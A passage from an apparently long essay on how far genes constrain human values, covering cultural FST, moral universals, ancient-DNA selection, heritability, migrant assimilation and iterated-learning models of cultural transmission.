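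Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, compared cultural and genetic *F*<sub>ST</sub> for neighbouring populations. They calculated cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub> for 150 pairs of neighbouring countries from the World Values Survey and took genetic *F*<sub>ST</sub> from earlier published work. Richerson and colleagues summarise the result as a cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub> about ten times as large as the genetic one. According to *The cultural group selection hypothesis*, a post about the paper, Bell and colleagues had good reasons to think that their cultural estimates were too low.

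They wanted to know whether competition between groups could spread a norm that helps a group but costs the people who follow it. In a standard model, such a norm can spread if

group benefit / individual cost > (1 − *F*<sub>ST</sub>) / *F*<sub>ST</sub>.

With an *F*<sub>ST</sub> of 0.01, a norm's benefit to the group has to be more than 99 times its harm to the individual, compared with nine times for an *F*<sub>ST</sub> of 0.1. So competition between groups could more easily spread such a norm through culture, which has the higher *F*<sub>ST</sub>, than through genes.

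Migration helps explain why the two figures differ so much. Khan points out in *Why culture is chunky and genes are creamy* that a single migrant per generation is enough to stop two populations from drifting apart genetically. A migrant's child gets half its genes from each parent but usually grows up speaking the local language and following local customs. In Roman legend, the Romans abducted women from the neighbouring Sabines, and the children were half Sabine by descent but wholly Roman in culture.

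*F*<sub>ST</sub> is a share of total variation, and the totals for genes and values are different, so the tenfold difference does not mean that people's values differ ten times as much as their genes. The comparison does not show whether genetic differences cause any of the cultural ones. Countries are also unusual groups because their own schools, courts and broadcasters can make citizens more alike.

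Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied groups without such institutions of their own. They asked 759 herders from four ethnic groups in northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, about 49 norms on matters such as raiding, punishment and family life. Cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub> ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between pairs of ethnic groups, and was at most 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same ethnic group. For comparison, Handley and Mathew cite a genetic study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which the largest genetic *F*<sub>ST</sub> was 0.002.

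Cultural differences between ethnic groups are not large everywhere. In World Values Survey answers, only about 1–2% of the variation lies between ethnic groups within the same country. The Kenyan groups speak different languages and compete for pasture, and the researchers asked about norms that matter to herders, all of which may have raised the measured differences between them. Cultural difference in Kenya also closely tracked distance, so some of what looks like a boundary between peoples may be gradual change from place to place.

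All these figures come from what people say, but experiments with money have found differences in what people do as well. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Richerson and colleagues describe a Tanzanian village where researchers played this game with two ethnic groups. The Sukuma made some of the most generous average offers on record, while the Pimbwe made quite low ones. In another experiment, people in 16 societies could pay money into a common pot and fine one another. Players everywhere fined people who contributed little, but in some societies they also fined those who contributed a lot.

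Studies of cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub> could miss the inborn biases that affect values most strongly, which limits what they can show about how tightly genes bound values. If everybody agrees about something, there is no variation to divide up, so the agreement doesn't affect the figure. Surveys also tend to omit questions on which everybody would agree, such as whether parents should feed their children.

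### What recurs

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues looked for agreement directly. In their theory, "Morality as Cooperation", morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems that arise whenever people live together. *Trust and Cooperation* lists the seven types of morality the theory predicts: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity (returning favours), bravery, respect, fairness in dividing things, and property rights. Bravery and respect are both ways to settle conflicts, since one person may display strength and another may defer.

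Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory on 60 societies, using a large archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of how a people live). They checked whether the descriptions mentioned each of the seven kinds of behaviour and whether people considered it good or bad. The descriptions nearly always mentioned the behaviours, and people approved of them.

If a society could as easily consider each of the seven bad as good, there would be 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible patterns, but the ethnographies point to just one. Nobody has found a people who admire cowardice, cheating and disloyalty to their families. This regularity is fair evidence that genes bound values tightly.

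Richerson and colleagues complain that most ethnographers who study small societies report the norm and neglect individual variation, so the archive may make societies look more united than they were. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust, which lies behind moral rules about purity.

A more serious objection is that two societies can approve of the same seven values and still want opposite outcomes because they rank them differently. Suppose a woman sees her brother steal a goat. She can be loyal to him by keeping quiet or uphold respect for property by testifying. One society may despise her for testifying and another for keeping quiet, although both approve of family loyalty and respect for property. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and a test of only whether a society considers each one good can't distinguish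 between those rankings.

Societies also differ over who is owed this treatment. Handley and Mathew report that when a Turkana warrior shows cowardice in a cattle raid, men of his own age group beat and fine him. Raiding is brave and loyal, but it is also theft from the herders who own the cattle. Herders from different groups can all believe in helping their own group and still disagree about whom to help. Handley and Mathew also gave respondents short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger from another group. When the cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub> between the groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a respondent favoured cooperating fell by nearly half.

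Slavery is the hardest case for anyone reassured by the seven universals. A slaveholder could love his family, keep his promises and divide an inheritance fairly. He could also appeal successfully to property rights. When Parliament ended slavery in the British colonies, it granted the owners £20 million in compensation and gave the enslaved people nothing. Both sides of the argument over slavery could accept all seven values, so universals this general ruled out neither slavery nor its abolition.

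### Values that nobody has tried

New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. An observer who studied every national parliament a year earlier could have concluded that excluding women from the vote was a political universal. The human genome had not changed in between, so women's suffrage must already have been within the range that human genes allow.

If even one society has held a value, people can hold it, at least in that society's circumstances. The absence of a value from the record is much weaker evidence that people can't hold it, so the record gives only a lower bound on the range of values people could hold, and the true range could be much wider.

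A sample of societies can easily miss a rare value. If 1% of societies held a certain value, a random sample of 60 would include none of them about 55% of the time, and a random sample of 186, the size of a standard sample in anthropology, would include none about 15% of the time. Singh (2025) notes in *Cultural Universals* that the societies in such samples are not fully independent, so they carry less information than their number suggests. Most tests also cover only living or recently studied peoples.

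Studies of a wider range of societies have overturned some supposed universals. Psychologists found that personality varies mainly along five dimensions in wealthy industrial countries, but researchers found two among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia. Lullabies occur in a wide range of societies, but the Northern Aché of Paraguay seem to have lost them after their population shrank sharply several times. Singh still thinks the psychological capacities behind lullabies are universal, so it seems a practice can disappear while the inborn inclination towards it remains.

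There is also a theoretical reason to expect the range of human values to extend beyond what anyone has seen. In models that Richerson and colleagues describe, punishment can keep almost any norm in place if it burdens the punisher little and hurts the offender a lot. If a village fines anyone who whistles after dark, each villager does better by staying quiet, even if they all privately think the rule is silly. However, the models cover behaviour, and a villager who obeys from fear doesn't necessarily value silence. The models also show only that a norm can persist once a group has it, not how often groups would adopt it.

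The claim that genes tightly limit the range of values societies could reach is hard to support from history, because nobody can observe societies that never existed. The historical record is a better guide to the long-run distribution of values, because values that recur in unrelated societies are probably ones that groups often arrive at. But the record covers only the conditions in which people have lived so far.

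### Why a universal need not come from genes

A trait can be widespread because societies copied it from one another. Singh gives the example of keeping dogs, which nearly all peoples do, though nobody has a gene for it. Societies can also arrive at the same solution separately because they face the same problem. It is often hard to tell how much biology contributes to a widespread trait, and researchers still disagree about how much it contributes to music, which every known society has. Even weak inborn biases might produce a universal trait if cultural transmission strengthens them.

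Curry's theory leaves the same question open, since it allows for both biological and cultural solutions. For example, people may respect others' property because they have an inborn sense of ownership, or because any group with too little to go round finds constant fighting over possessions ruinous and settles on rules about who keeps what. The ethnographies of the 60 societies would look the same either way, because all of the people in them had human genes and all of the societies faced some kind of scarcity. Separating the two explanations would require evidence from humans who had never known scarcity, or from non-human agents that had experienced it.

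Variation is just as hard to interpret. Biologists call the range of traits that one set of genes can produce in different environments its "reaction norm". Singh's example is sexual jealousy, which is much more severe in some societies than in others. Part of the difference seems to vary with how much fathers invest in their children and how certain they can be that the children are theirs. If so, jealousy works like the jukeboxes, and its wide variation doesn't show that genes bound it loosely.

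The source of a universal human norm affects whether it would carry over to an AI collective. Agents that share a limited supply of computing power must divide it, so they might settle on rules of fairness or ownership even if nothing in their weights favoured such rules. But they have no children to raise or siblings to protect, so a norm that humans everywhere share because of family life might never arise among them.

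## Has the genome stayed fixed, and do genes explain cultural differences?

The argument from human history works only if genes have changed too little to account for the changes in people's values, and if genetic differences between societies are not the reason their values differ. Some genes have changed, though, and culture helped cause the best-documented change.

### Milk came first

In the usual story, milk drinking and lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk sugar as an adult, spread together, each encouraging the other. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) tested this against nearly 7,000 fat residues from ancient pots and the DNA of about 1,800 prehistoric people. The order of events was different:

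1. The first farmers brought dairying with them into most of Europe, and milk use was widespread from the start.
2. Almost none of these farmers had lactase persistence.
3. The earliest known carrier of the main gene variant for it lived in about 4700–4600 BC.
4. The variant became fairly common only by about 2000 BC, nearly three thousand years later. It now makes up about 75% of the copies of the gene in the British Isles and 26% in Mediterranean Europe.

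Europeans used milk for thousands of years before most of them could digest it well. The amount of milk fat in a region's pots didn't help predict how fast the gene variant that helps adults digest milk spread there. In a modern British sample, 92% of people without the variant drink ordinary cow's milk, and people without it live about as long and have about as many children as people with it.

The researchers propose that milk was dangerous only in bad times. The diarrhoea it can cause is a nuisance to a healthy adult but can kill someone who is starving or already ill. A model in which selection followed booms and busts in population, a rough sign of famine, made the genetic data 689 times more probable than a model in which selection was constant. A model based on how densely people lived, a rough sign of disease, made the data 284 times more probable than constant selection did. Sunlight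 also predicted the pattern, so the cause is not settled. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (2024) adds that selection on DNA near the lactase gene began thousands of years before the variant appeared, so milk digestion can't explain all of that selection.

In China, by contrast, milk consumption has risen more than 25-fold in five decades, even though most people there lack lactase persistence. The custom spread within a lifetime, too quickly for genes to change in response.

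### Selection in the last ten thousand years

Lactase persistence used to look like one of a few exceptions. The first search for selection across ancient genomes, in 2015, found 12 places in the genome where selection had acted, and a search in 2024 found 21. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) found 479, using DNA from 15,836 ancient people in Europe and the neighbouring Near East, along with 6,438 living people.

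Such work is difficult because a variant can become common through migration rather than selection. Akbari and colleagues therefore predicted how common each variant should be in a population from how closely its members were related to everyone else in the sample. Then they checked whether adding the date improved the prediction. If a variant kept becoming more common over time, by more than ancestry could explain, selection was the likely cause.

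Many of the 479 places affect immunity. One variant that raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost zero to about 20% in four thousand years, presumably because it protected people against some infection. Traits related to mental health and behaviour were no more common among the strongest signals than chance would predict. This kind of selection caused only about 2% of all the change in how common variants were in the West Eurasian genome. Migration, chance and other kinds of selection caused the rest.

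Akbari and colleagues also looked at traits related to behaviour, using polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants on a trait, as measured in people today. Over ten thousand years, the average score rose by 0.63 standard deviations for years of schooling, 0.74 for intelligence tests and 1.12 for household income, and fell by 0.74 for schizophrenia. The rises came mostly before two thousand years ago.

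A change in a genetic score doesn't show that selection acted on the trait the score is named for. The score for smoking fell by 0.68, but Europeans had no tobacco until after 1492, so selection can't have acted on smoking. It also can't have acted on years of schooling among people who had no schools. The variants that raise the schooling score overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on something like metabolism. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* (2025) found no overall selection on variants linked to dyslexia in the past 15,000 years.

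The schooling result also appeared when Akbari and colleagues used effects measured in East Asians, whose population history is separate, so it is probably not just a trace of ancient migrations. The result was much weaker when they used comparisons within families, which remove the influence of parents' genes on the home. None of the twelve traits they highlight is a value or a norm.

Evidence from the rest of the world is thinner. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from five world regions and found 31 signals of selection.

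### Two speeds

The thousand years in Lumsden and Wilson's rule is enough time for genetic change, but usually only a small one. By Akbari and colleagues' equation for selection, a variant that starts as 10% of the copies of a gene would reach about 11.4% after a thousand years under selection of the median strength among their 479 cases. Under the strongest selection they found, it would reach about 19%.

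Attitudes have moved much faster. Australian support for obedience in children fell from 39% to 18% in about forty years. If people's leanings towards obedience follow a bell curve, and those above a fixed point on it call obedience important, then the average leaning dropped by 0.64 standard deviations. Of the three scores for schooling, test results and income, the income score moved furthest, but at its average pace it would shift by less than 0.005 standard deviations in forty years.

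That means the attitude changed more than a hundred times faster, although the comparison is rough. Australian attitudes to obedience are a fast-changing example, and some customs have lasted for millennia. Change also tends to look faster over short periods, because reversals cancel out over long ones. But many of the Canadians whose views on homosexuality shifted between 2000 and 2020 were adults throughout, and their genes did not change.

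### What heritability measures

Slow genetic change doesn't tell us why people differ from one another now. For that, researchers use heritability, which is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences:

*h*² = genetic variance / total variance.

Everyone in two imaginary valleys has a score for how much they value obedience. A person's score is their valley's average, plus or minus 8 points for genes, plus or minus 6 points for upbringing, with each sign equally likely and independent of the other. The variance from genes is 8² = 64 and the variance from upbringing is 6² = 36, so heritability in each valley is 64/(64 + 36) = 0.64.

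Now suppose the average is 40 in the eastern valley and 70 in the western one, because western schools drill obedience into their pupils. The two valleys have the same mix of genes. Genes explain 64% of the variation within each valley but none of the 30-point gap between them. If eastern babies grew up in the west, they would score 70 on average.

This example shows that we can't tell from heritability within a society whether real gaps between societies have a genetic component.

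Like cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub>, heritability leaves out whatever everyone shares, so it is a poor measure of how tightly the shared human genome limits values. It would be useless for copies of an AI model with identical weights.

### Twins and politics

Most estimates of heritability come from twins. Identical twins start life with the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people, as *How to estimate heritability* (2022) explains. In the simplest version of the method, heritability is twice the difference between the two kinds of twins' correlations:

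*h*² = 2(*r*<sub>identical</sub> − *r*<sub>fraternal</sub>).

A correlation of 1 would mean that one twin's score perfectly predicts the other's, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict it. In a large Australian sample, identical twins' scores for conservatism correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women. If identical twins correlated at 0.62 and fraternal twins at 0.45, which is a made-up figure, heritability would be 0.34. Shared upbringing would account for another 0.28, and the remaining 0.38 would come from experiences the twins did not share and measurement error.

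Large studies over four decades have mostly put the heritability of social and political attitudes between 0.3 and 0.6. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* lists heritability estimates for conservatism of 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women from a study of twins and their relatives in Virginia, and 0.56 from twins who grew up apart. Another study it lists found no sign of genetic influence before age 20 and clear signs afterwards. Perhaps genes matter more once people leave home and can choose their own friends, newspapers and churches.

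The main objection is that the method assumes identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of fraternal twins, at least in ways that affect the attitude. If identical twins share more friends, and those friends influence their politics, the formula wrongly attributes the resulting similarity to genes. Studies of twins who grew up apart avoid much of this problem, but there are few such twins, and adoption agencies may have placed them in similar homes.

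The simple formula can also underestimate heritability, because people tend to marry others who share their politics. If that makes parents genetically alike in the relevant respects, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variation. For this reason, one early study of conservatism, which *Missing compared to what?* (2018) re-examines, added data on spouses. Later designs include more relatives. In *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) modelled twins together with their siblings and parents in 1,440 German families.

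Studies without twins have a problem similar to the one critics find in twin studies. Much classic research took the resemblance between parents and children as evidence of the effects of upbringing, but *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (2024) points out that shared genes could produce the same resemblance. It also reports that political personality shares genetic influences with trust and altruism.

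That suggests that genes influence broad temperament, while people's society determines the content of their politics. Someone who dislikes upheaval may defend a king in one country and a communist party in another. So even if twin studies are right about heritability, they don't show that a society's genes decide what its conservatives want to conserve.

### How culture changes heritability

In *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna argue that heritability depends on culture, including how fast new practices appear and how widely they spread. In the western valley, for example, heritability could change even if nobody's genes did. If one way of bringing up children spread to every family there, the effect of upbringing might shrink from 6 points to 2, and heritability would rise from 0.64 to 64/68 = 0.94. If families instead tried out many new ways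 and the effect grew to 12 points, heritability would fall to 64/208 = 0.31.

The heritability estimate also depends on who is sampled. Putting both valleys in one sample would add the difference between them to the total variance, raising it to 325 and giving a heritability of 0.20.

Shuker and Dickins (2022), in *Measuring heritability*, accept that cultural variation affects heritability estimates, but they deny that an estimate meant to apply across populations was ever a plausible goal. In their view, a heritability figure applies only to the context in which it was measured. If so, a twin study in Virginia is weak evidence of how far genes would influence attitudes in a society with very different schools and churches.

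In *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation*, Waring, Wood and Xue (2021) hypothesize that cultural adaptation is replacing genetic adaptation over the long run. They suggest that Uchiyama and colleagues' analysis could help to test this. They may have in mind something like spectacles, which make inherited differences in eyesight matter less.

### Migrants and their descendants

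Migration is the closest we can get to swapping babies between two countries to see whose values they grow up with. The migrants' descendants inherit genes from the old country and grow up in the new one.

Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture*, used American surveys from 1978 to 2014 to compare four generations of people with British, Irish, German, Italian, Polish, Scandinavian or Mexican ancestry. Because they couldn't follow actual families, they treated immigrants born around 1900 as the first generation, people born to immigrants about 25 years later as the second, and so on. For 24 attitudes, they measured the gap between each group and an American norm based on Americans of European descent whose families had been in the country for at least four generations. The table gives the share of cases in which the first generation's gap had at least halved.

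| Attitudes | By the second generation | By the fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, such as trust in others | 33% | 81% |
| Family and children | 43% | 67% |
| Gender roles | 43% | 64% |
| Abortion | about 57% | 57% |
| Sexual behaviour | about 43% | 43% |
| Role of government | about 43% | 43% |

Trust is the clearest example of slow but substantial change. The gap between a group's level of trust and the norm had halved in only one of the seven groups by the second generation, but in five by the fourth. Anyone who studied only immigrants' children would have concluded that trust hardly changes. Among Americans of Italian and Mexican descent, trust was still well below the norm in the fourth generation.

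Giavazzi and colleagues explain the differences by what people gain or lose from changing their views. Someone who shares the majority's expectations about trust and fairness can deal with more people, so people gain a lot by adopting them. Changing one's views on sex or religion brings less practical benefit, and parents may object more. Attitudes to women fit this explanation fairly well. Views about working mothers converged quickly, and views about women in politics more slowly.

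Some of the convergence in the table may not be real. The first-generation samples are small, so some of the gaps are large by chance and would tend to shrink in later generations anyway. If every measured gap were random error of the same size in both generations, about 30% of them would appear to halve. The figure would be higher if the errors were larger in the first generation. So 43% for sexual behaviour is weak evidence of any convergence, but 81% for cooperation is hard to explain by chance.

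Intermarriage is another complication, because a fourth-generation Italian American may have only one Italian great-grandparent. Genes from the majority could then explain some of the convergence. But if the original gaps were genetic, intermarriage should shrink them all by roughly the same proportion, and trust converged much more than views on sex. Families and neighbourhoods that pass on some values more firmly than others would better explain this uneven convergence.

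The surveys also relied on people to say which ancestry they felt closest to. Those who had fully assimilated may have named none, which would make convergence look slower than it was. Migrants may not have been typical of people in their home countries.

### What is left of the premise

The human genome has changed more than slightly over several thousand years, at least in West Eurasia. But the argument depends only on genetic change over the last few centuries being far too slow to explain how values changed, and the evidence for that is very good. For example, Britain went from leading the Atlantic slave trade to banning it within about a lifetime.

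The case is less complete for differences between societies. Studies of migrants' descendants give fair evidence that upbringing and surroundings account for much of the gap in trust. The gaps in sexual morality and politics that remain after a century could come from what parents teach, from genes or from both, and the American surveys can't separate them. Changes in values that took thousands of years are even harder to interpret, because migration and selection were also changing people's genes.

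## How can weak inborn biases shape a whole culture?

Weak inborn biases can greatly change a group's values over time because every new child starts with the same biases, so they act again in each generation. This can happen even though teaching and example seem to override them easily, since a child born in one society can usually grow up with the values of another.

Researchers who study the evolution of language have worked out when weak inborn biases can shape a whole culture. Children aren't born speaking French or holding a view on who owns a stray goat. They learn both from people who were once learners themselves. The researchers call this iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner.

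### Learners in a chain

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a chain with one learner per generation. The first learner sees some examples of behaviour and forms a hypothesis about the rule behind them. She then follows that rule, and the second learner sees only a small part of what she does. This limit on the evidence that passes between learners is called the transmission bottleneck.

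The learners combine their biases with the evidence by Bayes' rule, a standard formula in probability theory:

*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*).

The prior, *P*(*h*), is how probable the learner considers a hypothesis *h* before seeing any evidence, and it represents the learner's bias. *P*(*d* | *h*) is how probable the examples *d* would be if *h* were true, and *P*(*d*) is their average probability over all the hypotheses. The result, the posterior *P*(*h* | *d*), is how probable the learner considers *h* after seeing the examples. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. They add that the prior need not be wholly inborn, since knowledge of other subjects and limits on memory also affect it.

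What a learner adopts depends on what the previous learner held, but not on anything earlier. This makes the sequence a Markov chain. The toy model of values A and B was a Markov chain too, with made-up switching probabilities. In the Bayesian model, these probabilities follow from the learners' bias and the evidence they see. If the previous learner held hypothesis *j*, the chance that the next one adopts *i* is

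*q*<sub>*ij*</sub> = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *P*(adopt *i* | *d*) *P*(*d* | *j*),

where the sum runs over every set of examples the learner might see.

A learner who thinks there is a 70% chance that A is the local norm still has to choose between A and B. Kirby describes two sensible ways to do it in *Innateness and culture*, a lecture on these models. The learner can sample, adopting A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, or always adopt the most likely option, here A.

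Griffiths and Kalish prove that if learners sample, the long-run distribution is exactly the prior. To see why, imagine a generation that already holds each hypothesis as often as the prior would suggest. The examples it produces then have the frequencies *P*(*d*) that the next generation expects, and that generation adopts each hypothesis with frequency

Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *P*(*h* | *d*) *P*(*d*) = *P*(*h*),

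which is the prior again. So a chain that reaches the prior stays there. It gets there from any starting point, provided that every hypothesis can eventually give way to every other. The starting point is a single piece of information that gradually gets lost, whereas the prior acts on every learner. The width of the bottleneck affects how fast the chain moves but not where it ends up.

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, found that cultural transmission can magnify a weak bias into a near-universal pattern when learners pick the most likely option instead of sampling options in proportion to their probability.

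### Two norms about a goat

Suppose a village may hold one of two norms about stray goats: under norm A the finder returns the goat, and under norm B the finder keeps it. Learners are slightly biased towards A, with a prior of 0.6. Each learner sees the previous learner deal with two goats, and each time there is a 0.1 chance that the behaviour is misleading. For example, someone who holds A might keep a goat because its owner has moved away.

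| What the learner sees | Chance if the previous learner held A | Chance if the previous learner held B | Learner's posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goats returned | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| One returned, one kept | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Two goats kept | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

It is easy to override this bias in any one learner. Two examples of B reduce the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.02.

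Learners who pick the likeliest option adopt B only if they see two goats kept. They therefore switch from A to B with probability 0.01, and from B to A with probability 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. In the long run, A holds 0.19/(0.19 + 0.01) = 95% of the time. The bias affects these learners' choice only when the evidence is evenly split, but they then always choose A. Learners who sample choose A only 60% of the time when the evidence is split, and A holds 60% of the time in the long run.

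In this model, when learners choose the likeliest option, the direction of their bias matters far more than its strength. Any prior on A from just above 0.5 to about 0.988 gives the same 95% for A. Two examples of B favour B by a factor of 81, so they outweigh the bias unless learners start out more than 81 times as confident in A as in B, in which case they never adopt B. If the prior on A is below 0.5, the result reverses and B prevails 95% of the time.

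In the next case, each learner sees ten goats instead of two. In the table, a chain has "forgotten" its start when the starting norm's influence has fallen to about a third of its original size.

| Learners | Examples | Switch from A to B | Switch from B to A | A in the long run | Generations to forget the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2 | 0.088 | 0.133 | 60% | about 5 |
| Pick the likeliest | 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 95% | 5 |
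| Sample | 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 60% | about 480 |
| Pick the likeliest | 10 | 0.00015 | 0.0016 | 92% | about 560 |

The same range of priors gives the 92% in the last row. So with ten examples, the long-run distribution is almost as tight as with two, but drift is more than a hundred times slower. At 25 years per generation, the influence of the starting norm would fade in about 125 years with two examples and 14,000 years with ten. A village that began with norm B and saw ten examples per generation would probably keep it for longer than farming has existed. Anyone who visited a few such villages with different starting norms would see lasting variety and might wrongly conclude that inborn bias had no effect.

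Picking the most likely option amplifies a bias only when the evidence is ambiguous. If each learner saw three goats, the evidence could never split evenly, and a learner with a prior of 0.6 would go with the majority. A would then hold only 50% of the time, less often than it does among samplers.

Griffiths and Kalish have an example that shows how much is needed. Two languages agree about a share *s* of situations, and each learner sees one example, which is misleading with probability ε. If learners pick the likeliest language, and their prior for the one they favour is below 1 − ε, that language holds in the long run for a fraction

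(*s* + (1 − *s*)ε) / (*s* + 2(1 − *s*)ε)

of the time. With ε at 0.05, this is 50% if the languages never agree, 76% if they agree about a tenth of situations and 95% if they agree about half.

Rival norms often lead to the same behavior in most situations. Someone who believes in never lying and someone who believes in lying only to spare people's feelings will both tell the truth about the price of a cow. A child who watches either of them sell a cow can't tell which norm the seller follows, so the child's inborn bias determines which one the child adopts.

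Real people probably fall somewhere between the two kinds of learner. Griffiths and Kalish cite many experiments in which people match their choices to the probabilities, as samplers do. Intermediate learners give intermediate results. If the learners in the two-goat village chose between A and B in proportion to the squares of their probabilities, A would hold about 67% of the time. The strength of the bias would also affect the results for such learners.

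### From a slight preference to a near-universal

A language has far more than two possible states. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, an earlier conference version of the 2007 paper, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths model languages with four meanings. Each meaning belongs to one of four classes, as verbs belong to conjugations in some languages, so there are 256 possible languages. Four of them are completely regular, with every meaning in the same class, and 24 are completely irregular, with every meaning in a different one.

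The learners slightly prefer regularity. They consider any one regular language about 1.7 times as probable as any one irregular language. But there are six times as many irregular languages, so before seeing evidence they still consider the local language more likely to be completely irregular than completely regular. The next table multiplies Dowman and colleagues' figure for a single language of each type by the number of languages of that type.

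| | Completely regular | Completely irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Learners' prior | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| Long run, 10 examples per learner | 58% | 0.08% |
| Long run, 6 examples per learner | 70% | 0.03% |
| Long run, 3 examples per learner | 84% | 0% |

A regular rule can survive if a learner sees one example of it, but an irregular form survives only if the learner sees that form. When learners see fewer examples, more irregular forms are lost, and they fill the gaps according to their bias. In Kirby's lecture, a much weaker bias towards regularity leads to the same long-run distribution of languages as a strong one. Some bias is still necessary, because when Dowman and colleagues gave every language the same prior probability, no language was clearly more probable in the long run.

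A linguist who met these learners' descendants would find regular languages nearly everywhere and might infer a strong inborn rule. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* warns against this inference, because the strength of a constraint in learners may be unrelated to how strongly it appears across languages. The seven moral values that recur in ethnographies could likewise rest on strong inborn constraints, or on slight leanings that many generations of learners have amplified.

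### Why natural selection might leave biases weak

Lumsden and Wilson thought that natural selection had produced their epigenetic rules. Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016), in *Culture shapes the evolution of cognition*, asked what kind of bias selection would produce in a species with culture. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, describes the simplest form of their model, in which people speak one of two types of language. Everyone has many genes that each favour type 1 or type 0, and the share that favour type 1 is that person's prior for it. Each generation goes through three steps:

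1. Each learner hears examples, a few of them misleading, from a random member of the previous generation and adopts the likeliest type.
2. Learners whose language matches that of more of their peers have more children.
3. The children inherit their parents' genes, with occasional mutations.

The researchers started one population with no bias and another that could learn only type 1. In both, the first generation learned from a mix of the two types with slightly more of type 1. Both populations ended up with almost everyone speaking type 1 and everyone having a very weak inborn preference for it.

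Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, explains the result by two effects of culture on selection. In unmasking, culture amplifies a slight bias, so a small genetic difference can tip the whole population towards one language, and learners who lean that way have an advantage while the language they hear is still mixed. Masking begins once nearly everybody speaks type 1, because children then hear so much of it that a weak preference serves them as well as a strong one. Selection no longer favours a stronger bias, and mutation erodes any strong bias that already exists. When the researchers removed culture and let genes alone determine each person's language, strong constraints did evolve.

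The result depends on what selection favors. Smith contrasts it with models in which faster learners have more children. In those models, a strong bias keeps its advantage because it speeds up learning, so it can evolve if the language doesn't change too quickly. Likewise, selection could probably maintain a strong inborn aversion to something that directly harms people's children, as incest does. The model of Thompson and colleagues fits norms whose main benefit is that other people share them, such as how to greet a stranger or divide a catch.

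So a value may be nearly universal even though the genes behind it have only a slight effect on each person. In this model the leash on each learner is long, but the group still ends up with almost the same values every time. The leash picture would lead us to expect a strong universal to need a short leash.

### Colours, drawings and birdsong

The learners so far have all been simulated. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, ran the process with people, using colour words, also an example in Lumsden and Wilson. They set up 30 chains of 13 people in Berkeley, California, and gave each chain a made-up language of two to six colour words. In 20 of the chains, a computer assigned the first set of labels at random, so one word might cover a dark green, a pale pink and a bright yellow.

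Each person saw six labelled examples per word, chosen at random, and then used the words to label all 330 colours in a standard chart. Some of those labels became the next person's examples. The examples stayed on the screen throughout, so people didn't have to memorise them, only work out what to call the roughly 300 colours without an example.

Xu and colleagues compared these naming systems with a survey in which speakers of 110 languages in non-industrial societies had named the same 330 colours. They measured the distance between two systems by the "variation of information", which is zero when both sort the colours in the same way and rises as one becomes less useful for predicting the other. The random systems started far from the surveyed languages, but from the fourth person onwards, the chains were not significantly further from those languages than the languages were from one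 another.

Almost any tidy system is closer to a real language than a random scatter is, so Xu and colleagues tested whether tidiness alone explained the match. They shifted the finished systems around the colour chart, so that a boundary between red and yellow, for example, might move into the greens. The shifted systems were just as tidy but matched the surveyed languages significantly less well. To test whether people had fallen back on English, the researchers had nine more participants sort the colours using six English words. The resulting systems were much closer to one another than to the chains' systems. But everyone in the experiment spoke English, and Xu and colleagues accept that only a study of speakers of many languages could fully separate inborn bias from experience.

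Participants couldn't choose whom to learn from, so a teacher's popularity or success can't explain the result. The chains reached a familiar pattern because one person after another filled gaps in similar ways.

In another experiment, which Kirby's 2017 review describes, Tamariz and Kirby had people copy an abstract drawing and pass their version to the next person. Some could look at the drawing while they copied it, and others drew from memory. The drawings changed in both groups, but those drawn from memory also became steadily simpler, so their scanned images compressed to smaller and smaller files. The others stayed about as complex as the original. Kirby notes that the bias towards simplicity may be too small to detect in a single act of copying. It simplified the drawings only when people worked from memory, so a group that keeps a text or picture in view may resist a bias that would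 reshape its oral traditions.

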